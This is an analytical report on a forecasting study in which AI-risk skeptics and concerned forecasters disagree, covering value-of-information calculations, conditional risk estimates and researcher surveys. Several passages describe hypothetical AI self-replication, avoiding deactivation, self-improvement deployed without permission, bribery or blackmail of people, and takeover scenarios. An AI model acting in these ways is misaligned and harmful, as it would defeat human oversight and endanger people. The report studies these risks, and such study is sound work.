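FRI then used two measures. Value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the risk from finding out whether C happens. It relies on the log score, a common way to grade forecasts, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually occurred. If a person believes the true probability is p, the expected gain in log score from forecasting p instead of q is

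K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. FRI's results use logarithms to base 10. The value of information averages the gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U|not C), P(U))

A question scores zero if neither answer would change the person's estimate, and close to zero if the only answer that would change it is very unlikely. A question gets the maximum score if its answer would show for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and FRI also reports each score as a percentage of that maximum.

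Value of discrimination is how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. It first needs a measure of how far apart two estimates are. FRI adds the divergence in both directions:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

This simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds. It therefore depends on both the percentage-point gap and the ratio between two people's estimates. FRI preferred a logarithmic scale because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

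If D(yes) and D(no) are the disagreements after each answer, then

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(yes) + (1 − w) × D(no)]

The weight w is the geometric mean of the two people's odds on C, converted to a probability. A positive result means that the two expect to disagree less once they know whether C is true, and a negative result means that they expect to disagree more.

### The crux that did most to bring people together

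The best crux was about dangerous capabilities. FRI asked whether, by the end of 2030, the testing organisation ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. FRI paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, some version of this question would reduce their disagreement more than any other question.

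FRI illustrates the result with a skeptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

For Yael, the value of information from the evaluators is about 0.0032, or 1.35% of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

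Blake and Yael now disagree by 22.7 percentage points. The gap grows to about 30.3 points if the evaluators find the capabilities and shrinks to 19.2 if they don't. The compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities that the evaluators will find them is 22.17%, so the smaller gap gets more than three-quarters of the weight in the expected disagreement. On FRI's logarithmic measure, their disagreement falls from 0.493 to an expected 0.466, a reduction of 5.35%.

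Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 1.22 percentage points, which is 5.35% of the original 22.7-point gap. But the 5.35% is a reduction on the logarithmic scale. Averaging the two gaps directly in percentage points gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of about 1.0 point.

On her own probabilities, Yael's estimate doesn't change on average. A 31.5% chance of rising to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of falling to 19.4% average out at her current 22.9%. The expected gap narrows because the compromise gives less weight than Yael does to the answer that would raise her estimate, so on the compromise probabilities her estimate falls on average.

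A question narrows the gap between two people's risk estimates, at least in percentage points, when the more worried person thinks the event more likely and would also be more worried if it happened. If the more worried person would instead find the event reassuring, the question widens the gap. This distinction matters a great deal for questions about economic growth.

The group medians for this crux follow a similar pattern to Blake and Yael's. The skeptics would raise their risk estimate from 0.10% to 1% if evaluators found the capabilities, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would lower its risk estimate to 22.78% if it did not happen by the deadline. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the case in which evaluators don't find the capabilities and the concerned group lowers its estimate slightly.

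### Three questions about rapid growth

Three of FRI's questions come closest to the beliefs that the critics have in mind.

"Transformative growth" means economic growth that takes world output, in some year up to 2070, more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. Because output is compared with its previous peak, a rapid recovery from a slump doesn't count.

"AI writes AI" is a question about self-improvement, namely whether, by 2030, an AI will write software that is better at writing AI software, without being asked to, and deploy it without permission.

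The "Fast efficiency gains" question is whether, by 2030, the computing power needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark will fall to a hundredth of its previous level within a month. FRI reports that both groups tended to treat this as a sign of self-improvement, because it is hard to see how humans alone could make AI so much more efficient so quickly.

These are the median answers.

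| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative growth | Concerned | 43% | 26% | 19.75% |
| | Skeptic | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| AI writes AI | Concerned | 10% | 30% | 20.71% |
| | Skeptic | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Fast efficiency gains | Concerned | 15% | 32% | 23.06% |
| | Skeptic | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

The probabilities the groups gave the three events lend the critics some support. The concerned group thought all three more likely than the skeptics did. The two groups' forecasts for transformative growth did not overlap, ranging from 15% to 75% in the concerned group and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics. The difference over growth is much clearer here than in the tournament, where its size depended on which survey one used. But FRI chose these participants because they disagreed about risk, so the comparison cannot show how closely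 beliefs about growth and risk are related among people in general.

Both groups' median risk estimates also rise when forecasters suppose that the events happen. The skeptics' estimate is five times as high with transformative growth as without it, three times as high with fast efficiency gains, and about twice as high with AI that writes AI. The concerned group's estimate rises by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the event.

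But the groups still disagree widely when they suppose rapid growth. The concerned group's median is 52 times the skeptics' if transformative growth happens, 107 times if there are fast efficiency gains, and 143 times if AI writes AI. Those ratios are smaller than the roughly 200-fold gap when the events don't happen, but the gaps in percentage points are larger. If belief in an explosion were the whole difference, as the critics claim, skeptics who supposed one would give an estimate near the concerned group's 30%.

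The skeptics could have given much higher conditional estimates without contradicting their low overall ones. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.10% and the chance of transformative growth at 2% could consistently put the risk given growth as high as 5%, because 2% of 5% is 0.10%. The skeptics' median conditional estimate was 0.5%, a tenth of that. Their answers reflect a belief that humanity would very probably survive transformative growth, as well as doubt that the growth will happen.

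All but one participant thought that AI writing and deploying better AI on its own initiative would be a bad sign, and the exception thought it would make no difference. But for the median pair of participants, learning whether this happens would remove only 1.58% of their disagreement. For fast efficiency gains, the figure was 1.43%.

More ordinary kinds of progress mattered even less. FRI asked whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the skeptics 10%, but the answer had no value of information for the median person in either group. The skeptics, though less worried, also expected more than the concerned group did of two specific AI abilities. They gave a 70% chance, against 65%, that AI would be able to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and a 20% chance, against 10%, that it would solve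 one of several famous open problems in mathematics.

The question each group found most informative, among those due by 2030, was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Those people were superforecasters for the skeptics and five AI safety researchers for the concerned group. If at least three of the five researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would be 6%, compared with about 32% if they did not. The median skeptic would not change their estimate in either case.

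### Why an economic boom would push the groups further apart

For the concerned group, transformative growth was more informative than any question due by 2030. The median participant in that group would gain 8.93% of the maximum possible information from the answer. To check whether this ranking depended on who took part, FRI repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the same people, allowing repeats. Transformative growth ranked above almost every other question every time. The median skeptic would gain only 0.02% of the maximum from the answer.

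The question also had a negative value of discrimination, meaning that the median pair could expect to disagree about 5.3% more once they knew the answer. Surprisingly, the medians in the table seem to imply the opposite. If we put them into FRI's formula as though they came from one concerned person and one skeptic, the disagreement shrinks by about 13%.

The explanation is that participants did not agree about whether growth would be good or bad news.

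| If transformative growth happens | Concerned | Skeptic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is higher | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Risk is lower | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No change | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Six of the eleven concerned participants would be less worried in a world with transformative growth, although the group's median risk estimate is higher with growth than without it. Group medians can therefore move in the opposite direction from most individual estimates.

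One of them, whom FRI calls Xander, put the risk at 35% but would lower it to about 25% if such growth occurred. He thought a year of it would mean that AI at least as capable as humans, and almost certainly far more capable, already existed and had not killed everyone within that year. Another, Stella, also saw such growth as reassuring, because it would show that people had found a way to control very powerful AI.

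Participants who would be more worried if growth were rapid treated that growth mainly as evidence of how powerful AI had become. The skeptic Hank suggested that global society might be more vulnerable to disruption by AI if the whole world shared AI's technological developments. A person can accept arguments for both more and less worry, and whether their risk estimate rises or falls then depends on which arguments seem stronger.

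An invented example shows how this widens the gap. Suppose a concerned participant gives transformative growth a 43% chance and puts the risk at 15% if it happens and 28% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is about 22.4%. A skeptic gives growth a 2% chance and puts the risk at 0.1% either way. FRI's method gives a compromise of 11% between the two growth forecasts. If both participants adopt it, the concerned participant's estimate rises to about 26.6%, because they now give more weight to the scenario they consider riskier, while the skeptic's stays at 0.1%.

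Every concerned participant thought rapid growth more likely than any skeptic did, so something similar should happen in most pairs that include one of the six. Those pairs make up 66 of the 121, just over half, which is enough to make the median pair diverge.

The split also weakens the critics' account. Most of the concerned group said they would be less afraid if explosive growth were certain. If people were afraid because they expected such growth, they should be more afraid when they suppose it is certain.

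### How much of the gap comes from the chance of growth?

Rosenberg and colleagues did not calculate how much of the difference between the groups' risk estimates is explained by their different expectations about growth. This report uses their medians to calculate how one group's risk estimate would change if it adopted the other's probability of transformative growth but kept its own views about how dangerous each outcome would be.

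With their own probability, the skeptics' overall risk is

2% × 0.50% + 98% × 0.10% = 0.108%

With the concerned group's probability, it is

43% × 0.50% + 57% × 0.10% = 0.272%

The skeptics' estimate would be two and a half times as high, an increase of only 0.16 percentage points. The same calculation puts the concerned group's overall risk estimate at about 22.4%, so the change would close less than 1% of the gap of about 22.3 percentage points between the groups. On a logarithmic scale, which compares the estimates by their ratio, it would close about 17% of the gap.

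If the concerned group adopted the skeptics' 2% instead, its overall risk would be

2% × 26% + 98% × 19.75% = 19.9%

That is a fall of about 2.6 points from 22.4%, or 11% of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, it is only about 2%.

The results depend on the choice of scale and direction, but all four are less than a fifth of the gap. Percentage points are the natural unit for estimating how many lives are at stake on average, while a logarithmic scale better shows changes in very small probabilities.

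Changing the groups' views about danger has a far larger effect. If the skeptics kept their 2% chance of transformative growth but adopted the concerned group's risk estimates for worlds with and without it, their overall risk would rise from 0.1% to 19.9%. That would close 89% of the gap between the groups in percentage points, or 98% on a logarithmic scale.

The same calculation for the other two questions gives even smaller changes when the groups exchange probabilities.

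| Question | Skeptics' risk, own probability | Skeptics' risk, concerned group's probability | Concerned group's risk, own probability | Concerned group's risk, skeptics' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative growth | 0.108% | 0.272% | 22.4% | 19.9% |
| AI writes AI | 0.102% | 0.111% | 21.6% | 20.9% |
| Fast efficiency gains | 0.104% | 0.130% | 24.4% | 23.2% |

These groups disagree about whether humanity would survive rapid growth, as Clara and Daniel did, and about how much danger there is without it, as Elena and Felix did. Of the invented pairs in the arithmetic of a disagreement, they look least like Anna and Boris, who differed only over how likely an explosion was.

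The medians combine answers from different people, so it helps to look at individual participants' answers too. On the question about AI that writes AI, FRI gives full figures for Pascal, a concerned participant, and Ash, a skeptic. FRI chose them because each was the median member of their group in how informative they found the question.

| | Pascal | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 9% | 0.1% |
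| Chance that AI writes AI by 2030 | 75% | 10% |
| Risk if it does | 10% | 0.12% |
| Risk if it does not | 6% | 0.0978% |

Ash gives AI a 10% chance of improving itself, and Pascal gives it 75%. On FRI's measure, learning the answer would remove 21.7% of their disagreement about risk, far more than for the median pair. But if Ash adopted Pascal's 75%, Ash's risk estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.114%. If Pascal adopted Ash's 10%, Pascal's risk estimate would fall from 9% to 6.4%, which would still leave about 70% of the gap.

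Pascal is also an awkward case for the critics because he or she gave this form of self-improvement a probability seven and a half times the concerned group's median, yet had the group's second-lowest initial risk estimate. One person can't establish a pattern, but the example shows that even among worried people, those who most expect self-improvement need not be the most afraid.

### What "no growth" leaves in

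The most serious problem with the decomposition is that a world without transformative growth could still have an intelligence explosion, because FRI's rules for the question exclude anything produced by AI that humans do not control. If humanity goes extinct, the rules also require the question to be settled as though one person were left, producing a single item of minimal value.

If AI improves itself explosively in 2045, escapes human control and kills everyone before output has grown by 15% in a year, the answer to the growth question is no. This is the sequence Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about, but it counts towards the risk *without* transformative growth. A yes requires an enormous boom that humans live through and whose output comes from AI they still control. This helps explain why so many worried participants found a yes reassuring.

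Based on the medians, about half of the concerned group's total risk (11.3 of 22.4 points) lies in worlds without transformative growth. That half could come from AI that improves itself and then kills people before the economy can boom, or from a slower loss of control, and these figures don't show how much comes from each. If most of it comes from the first, an intelligence explosion could matter far more to the concerned group than the decomposition suggests.

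The questions about AI writing AI and efficiency gains are closer to self-improvement, but they stop at 2030, while the risk question runs to 2100. The concerned group's 20.71% estimate "without" AI that writes AI therefore assumes only that this hasn't happened by 2030, and it includes worlds where it happens in 2031 or 2050. A fair test would need forecasts of the risk of catastrophe if no intelligence explosion occurs before 2100, which none of FRI's questions elicited.

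This limits what we can learn from the evidence about the concerned group. The skeptics' answers are easier to interpret, since they supposed that rapid growth had happened and still put the risk at 0.5% or less. But the two groups may have imagined different events. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system that rewrites itself and resists its developers, while someone who doesn't may picture a minor upgrade that meets the wording of the question. When discussing the evaluators crux, the skeptic James noted that the dangerous capabilities might exist only in a very weak form. If both groups had pictured the same system, their conditional estimates might have been closer.

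Most participants also seem to have considered what an event would tell them about the world, rather than what the event itself would cause. The skeptics' risk estimate may therefore have risen from 0.10% to 0.50% partly because they would expect powerful AI to arrive earlier.

### How steady the answers were

FRI calculated the estimates for a "no" from participants' other answers instead of asking for them, so any errors in those answers affect the results. Suppose someone gives growth a 43% chance and puts the risk at 30% if it happens. If their overall estimate is 25%, their implied risk without growth is about 21%. If their overall estimate were 22%, the implied risk would be about 16%. FRI discarded thirteen conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because a participant's answers contradicted one another.

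Participants also changed their answers when they had longer to think, or when the wording changed slightly. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that evaluators would find the dangerous capabilities when it answered in ten minutes, but 25% when it spent an hour on a nearly identical question. When participants had to suppose two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, the concerned group's median risk was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the longer one. That 20-point difference is larger than any effect of rapid growth in the table. Transformative growth was one of the four hour-long questions, while the two about self-improvement were ten-minute questions.

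With eleven people in each group, a few different recruits could have changed many of the medians. A larger sample would reduce that problem, but it would be less help with how participants were selected. FRI deliberately excluded people with intermediate risk estimates, such as 3% or 5%, so the results describe two groups that had already settled into very different views. People with intermediate estimates, or who are undecided, might be more sensitive to how fast AI improves, including the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

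People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. But within the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public had started to pay attention.

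## What the two groups disagreed about in the long run

Most questions in the 2023 collaboration ended in 2030, long before most of the events the two groups were arguing about. At one participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed everyone on long-term outcomes, and Rosenberg and colleagues compared the answers with the reasons participants had written down during the project.

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of American economists. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics, who thought AI would almost certainly not destroy humanity this century, and 88% among the concerned group.

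FRI asked participants in what year, if ever, they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", which suggests they thought displacement was less likely than not. Some participants added that displacement would not necessarily be bad.

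The 90% and 88% are the chances that powerful AI arrives by 2100, so the groups may also have disagreed about when in the century it would come. A skeptic could have had 2090 in mind and a concerned participant 2035. But that difference can explain only a few decades of the 405-year gap. If powerful AI exists by 2100, a skeptic who answered 2450 expects it to coexist with humans for at least 350 years before it displaces them, while a concerned participant who answered 2045 expects it to arrive and displace humans within 22 years of the survey.

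### Why the skeptics expected a delay of centuries

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the explanation in the skeptics' written reasons and in three follow-up calls. Some skeptics pointed out that AI could master 95% of cognitive domains and still leave a "long tail" of important tasks that need people. They compared this to self-driving cars, which handled ordinary roads years before they could cope with rare situations.

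Others cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often find abstract reasoning easier than physical skills that small children have. AI would need those skills to gain control of resources in the physical world. Ash, a skeptic who had seen how hard it is to keep machines running, doubted that AI could cause extinction without enormous advances in robotics. (FRI's pseudonyms begin with A to K for skeptics and P to Z for concerned participants.) The skeptics gave a 5% chance that by 2030 an AI system could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and the concerned group gave 20%. For the median pair, learning the answer would remove 2.8% of their disagreement about risk. That is small, but more than either question about self-improvement would remove.

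Skeptics also thought AI might run out of useful training data. Two of them expected limited gains from more text, so they said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do.

Finally, powerful AI might exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, because of its cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The skeptics gave this a 20.4% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

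The long tail, weak robots and a shortage of data all limit AI's abilities, whereas slow deployment means that people let AI do less than it could. Someone could expect AI far beyond human ability in 2060 and still answer 2450, if they thought people would keep it under control. Slow takeoff is therefore one reason for giving the skeptics' date, but the date is not a forecast of takeoff speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study lists the skeptics' expectations about superintelligent AI as a question for further research.

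The concerned group replied to most of these arguments. Ume thought a clever combination of existing methods would be enough to reach superintelligence, provided computing power kept growing. Quentin argued that AI could act without robots by bribing or blackmailing people, or by working entirely through computer systems. But Quentin also said the delay in working AI into the economy was the most interesting and helpful point the skeptics had made.

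### How much the delay could explain

Different forecasts of transformative growth accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the two groups' estimates of risk. But the growth question excluded output from AI that humans don't control, and the questions about self-improvement ended in 2030. The displacement dates cover the period in between. James, a skeptic, said that his or her view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, as one would expect if timing mattered a great deal.

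FRI's survey did not ask how likely a catastrophe would be if AI displaced humans by 2100. A rough calculation can still show how much the dates might matter, if we assume three things:

1. AI can cause an existential catastrophe only once it has displaced humans.
2. The concerned group is practically certain that this will happen by 2100.
3. A skeptic who answers 2450 thinks displacement equally likely in every year until it happens.

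From 2023 there are 427 years to 2450 and 77 to 2100, so this skeptic's chance of displacement by 2100 is

1 − 0.5^(77/427) ≈ 12%

At the end of the project, the median risk estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the other. If a concerned participant with the median estimate adopted the 12% chance of displacement but kept their view of what displacement would lead to, their risk estimate would fall to 2.4%. That would close 89% of the gap between the medians in percentage points, or 41% on a logarithmic scale.

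The skeptic's 0.12% risk of catastrophe, divided by a 12% chance of displacement by 2100, implies a 1% risk if displacement happens by then. A skeptic who became certain of displacement by 2100 would raise their estimate to 1%. This would close only 4% of the gap in percentage points, but again 41% on a logarithmic scale. In both cases, one person's estimate would still be about twenty times the other's, and disagreement about the date of displacement cannot explain that remaining difference.

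The third assumption is the weakest. A skeptic might think displacement is nearly impossible this century but much more likely later, and put the chance by 2100 at 1%. A concerned participant who adopted that figure would lower their risk estimate to 0.2%, and timing would explain almost the whole disagreement. We can't tell from the median date alone which kind of skeptic is typical, so the speed of progress after AI reaches human level could matter far more than we would infer from the answers to the questions about growth.

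### Which concerned participants relied on an explosion

Two members of the concerned group described something close to an intelligence explosion. Teshi thought that AI far better than human experts would follow soon after human-level AI, and that it would speed up research in ways that hiring more people could not. Xander expected that running AI researchers would cost much less than employing human ones, and described a loop in which automated research improves AI, which then does more research.

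Vincent's account depends less on rapid capability growth. Vincent argued that early human-level systems that could kill most people would still see humanity as a threat, so they would destroy human centres of power to prevent retaliation. They would not need to want everyone dead. A system whose goal was to add money to a bank account might find people useful for a while, then stop providing for them once they were obsolete. The AI must be strong enough to win a war, but it needn't have improved itself explosively. An AI with an overwhelming lead would have less reason to fear retaliation.

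Stella thought someone would eventually give a highly intelligent system a goal with no limit, such as making as much of something as possible. If developers had made other systems safe by restricting what they could do, those systems would be unable to stop it. That could happen after a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

Stella also explained why speed might matter. If AI progresses smoothly, no system will be much smarter than all the others. A superintelligent AI might then fail to break into military computers, because many nearly equal AIs have an interest in keeping it out. A large community of AIs with different interests might also uphold existing institutions. Thorstad similarly says that slower progress gives rivals time to compete. But Stella wrote this when asked for the skeptics' best arguments, so although it states their case fairly, it is weak evidence of Stella's own view.

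An explosion was central to the reasoning of some people in the concerned group, but not others. These examples don't establish how many people there were of each kind, or whether Teshi and Xander would have been less worried without that part of their reasoning.

### How common dangerous goals would be

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute a significant part of the disagreement to different views about what goals a powerful AI would have. The skeptics' best argument was that an AI could have an enormous variety of goals, and killing everyone would serve only a small share of them. Gus thought a superintelligent AI might just as readily do pure mathematics. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to kill every cockroach on Earth. Other skeptics added that violence and deception take a lot of effort, so a capable system would often find an easier way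 to achieve its goals.

Gus still put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other skeptics would find this high. No skeptic finished the project with an overall risk estimate above 2%. So Gus must have thought the remaining steps, such as people building such an AI by 2100 and the AI succeeding, were unlikely enough to reduce the 15% by a factor of at least seven.

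The concerned group replied that an AI's plans could kill people even if killing them wasn't its goal. Almost any large project needs energy and materials that humans currently use, and humans might interfere with it. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Stella added that training may not produce the goals developers intend. A system trained on human data can learn to imitate human behaviour without acquiring the mental processes behind it, and then behave quite differently in situations its training did not cover.

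One skeptic agreed that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, and in most cases this skeptic would be upset if it did not. They expected the AI to share human values because it would descend from earlier AIs trained on human data towards human-friendly goals. For someone with that view, a faster takeoff would make the change of power happen sooner but would not make it much more dangerous.

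Two of FRI's ten-minute questions show how differently the groups reasoned. One asked whether, by 2030, alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would have a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The other asked whether a panel of top superforecasters would be more than 90% confident in 2030 that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100.

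| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solution | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.82% |
| | Skeptic | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Extinction technology | Concerned | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| | Skeptic | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

Solving alignment would lower the concerned group's median estimate of extinction risk by more than 20 percentage points, at least twice the effect of any question about rapid growth, but it would not change the median skeptic's estimate. If the panel expected technology that could cause extinction, the skeptics' estimate would be about four times as high, while the concerned group's would stay the same.

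The alignment result fits the view that the concerned group fears AI with bad goals more than rapid growth in AI's abilities. It doesn't prove that speed is unimportant to them, since catastrophe might require both bad goals and a sudden leap in ability, and removing either would then remove most of the danger. The question also let the concerned group choose the experts who would judge the solution, so its members may have been reacting mainly to the idea that people they trusted were reassured.

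### Whether AI could kill everyone, and whether people would stop it

As in the tournament, skeptics doubted that even a hostile AI could reach everyone. This may be why the prospect of technology that could cause extinction affected them so much.

The concerned group's best answer was that an AI able to kill most people would have little reason to leave the rest alone. Riley thought that a system misaligned enough to kill 60% of the population would probably not care about the other 40% either. It might take the survivors' energy and materials, remove them as a nuisance, or kill them as a side effect of huge construction projects. Xander thought a superintelligence could easily kill more than 90% of people and would then lose valuable resources by sparing the rest.

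Killing everyone would be easier for a more capable AI, so this dispute is partly about takeoff speed. Blake thought humans could probably build an AI able to invent extinction technology eventually, but probably not within the next 77 years. That objection would weaken if Blake came to expect a rapid takeoff.

The dispute about society's response also depends on how quickly AI capabilities grow. Skeptics expected AI to cause visible trouble before it became unstoppable, and they expected people to react. James argued that AI experts underestimate how extensive the guardrails will be and how much even imperfect ones can help. A slow takeoff allows developers to learn by trial and error, but in a fast one, the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

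Concerned participants doubted that people would use the time well. Teshi called the leading laboratories reckless and said they neglected straightforward precautions. Zoe argued that countries would find it harder to cooperate on safety if they expected the best AI to give them a strategic advantage. These arguments could hold even if AI took decades to go from human level to far beyond it.

The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the American government would, by 2030, require developers to test AI systems before deploying them, while the skeptics gave it 10%. Neither group's median risk estimate depended on whether this happened, so the concerned group thought the requirement would do little to reduce the risk.

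### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included human extinction, a 50% fall in population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The question covered harm caused by people misusing AI as well as harm caused by the AI itself. These were the groups' median estimates of the chance that at least one of the outcomes would happen.

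| Period | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' median figures for the separate periods add up to 39.6%, above their 30% median for the whole thousand years, because group medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.

The question on which the two groups nearly agree covers a thousand years and also counts disasters milder than existential catastrophe. Before 2100, the concerned group's median is about 167 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe but only 4.6 times for the wider set of outcomes. Over a thousand years, the ratio for the wider set falls to 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from counting milder disasters. The gap in percentage points narrows only because of the longer period,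 since counting milder disasters before 2100 widens it from 20 points to 27.

Similar totals also hide different fears. FRI asked separately about three ways that AI could cause extinction by 2100.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI acts unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans misuse AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

These add up to 15.5% for the concerned group, nearly half of its 35% chance of any bad outcome before 2100, and 0.06% for the skeptics, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100. So the skeptics' 30% over a thousand years is not a forecast that AI will eventually wipe people out.

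The skeptics' risk is spread more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group's, as Rosenberg and colleagues say, but it still peaks in the 22nd century, at 12%. The 20% after 2200 covers more than eight centuries, an average of about 2.4 points per century. The peak comes well before 2450, when the median skeptic expects AI to displace humans. Perhaps many of the disasters the skeptics had in mind, such as wars fought with AI or misuse by governments, don't require AI to take over.

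Many skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason to set different policies for a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were far too dangerous to accept.

### Different starting points

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies the premises behind such disagreements as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Moral differences seem to have mattered little in FRI's study, where both groups wanted to prevent a catastrophe and thought even small risks were serious. Much of their disagreement was about causes, and about what kind of evidence can show the effects of a new technology.

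The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. Inventions take decades to spread, and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals when humans reached new continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

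Teshi described a related difference in how people calculate the risk. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. To use invented numbers, if four things must go wrong and each has a 20% chance of doing so, the risk is 0.16%. If three things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 73% and the risk is 27%. None of the individual probabilities is extreme, but the results are about as far apart as the two groups' estimates were.

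The two methods should agree if people use them consistently, but people often mistakenly treat linked events as independent. If AI rapidly became far more capable than people, it would be better at finding lethal weapons and at evading attempts to stop it, so the later failures would all become more likely. Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has good reason to reject an estimate made by multiplying many small probabilities, while someone who expects a slow one has more reason to think that a failure at one step could be caught at the next.

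Rosenberg and colleagues also found the concerned group more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that this willingness reflects a general difference in outlook only if the same people trust such arguments on other subjects. If they make an exception for AI, it may be special pleading. Another commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while anyone who expects continuity can cite the historical record. On that view, the concerned group uses long arguments because its position requires them, so their use is weak evidence about the group's habits of mind.

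The first commenter found this plausible but saw a problem for the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records. But those records cover only short-term questions.

FRI lists the role of personality as another open question. It noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI had not tested either idea.

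### What people's reasons reveal about their estimates

The participants' written reasons are good evidence of which arguments they knew. Kim, a skeptic, named self-improvement among the concerned group's best arguments, so at least one skeptic had considered it and remained unpersuaded. Each group could generally summarise the other's case well, but another commenter noticed that the skeptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

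The participants' written reasons are much weaker evidence about what caused their estimates. People often don't know why they believe something, and may find reasons afterwards for a view they took from friends or colleagues. FRI chose these participants for views they already held, so they may have come up with some of their written reasons after forming those views. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the differences in reasoning may come from a mixture of knowledge, training, personality and social incentives.

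A list of reasons also doesn't show how much each one contributes. James said a later century would be more dangerous because superintelligent AI would take a long time to build, then take time to become misaligned, and killing everyone would also take a long time. An intelligence explosion would remove the first delay and might shorten the other two, but James didn't say how much that would raise the estimate.

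## Surveys that ask AI researchers about an intelligence explosion

FRI's 2023 collaboration had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups without selecting people for their views. It invites everyone it can contact who has recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and asks about an intelligence explosion as well as extinction.

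Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. Researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. They expected an even chance by 2042 of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

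The median for the same extinction question was 5% in 2023, so it doubled in little more than a year. Opinion changed much less than the median did. Answers cluster on round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and 47% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, so a few people in every hundred moving from 5% to 10% would be enough to double the median. AI Impacts asks the question in three versions. With all three combined, the share giving at least 10% was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, and the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

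Portfolio covers extinction and timelines but not the questions about an intelligence explosion. The most useful results on those questions come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

### How likely researchers think an explosion is

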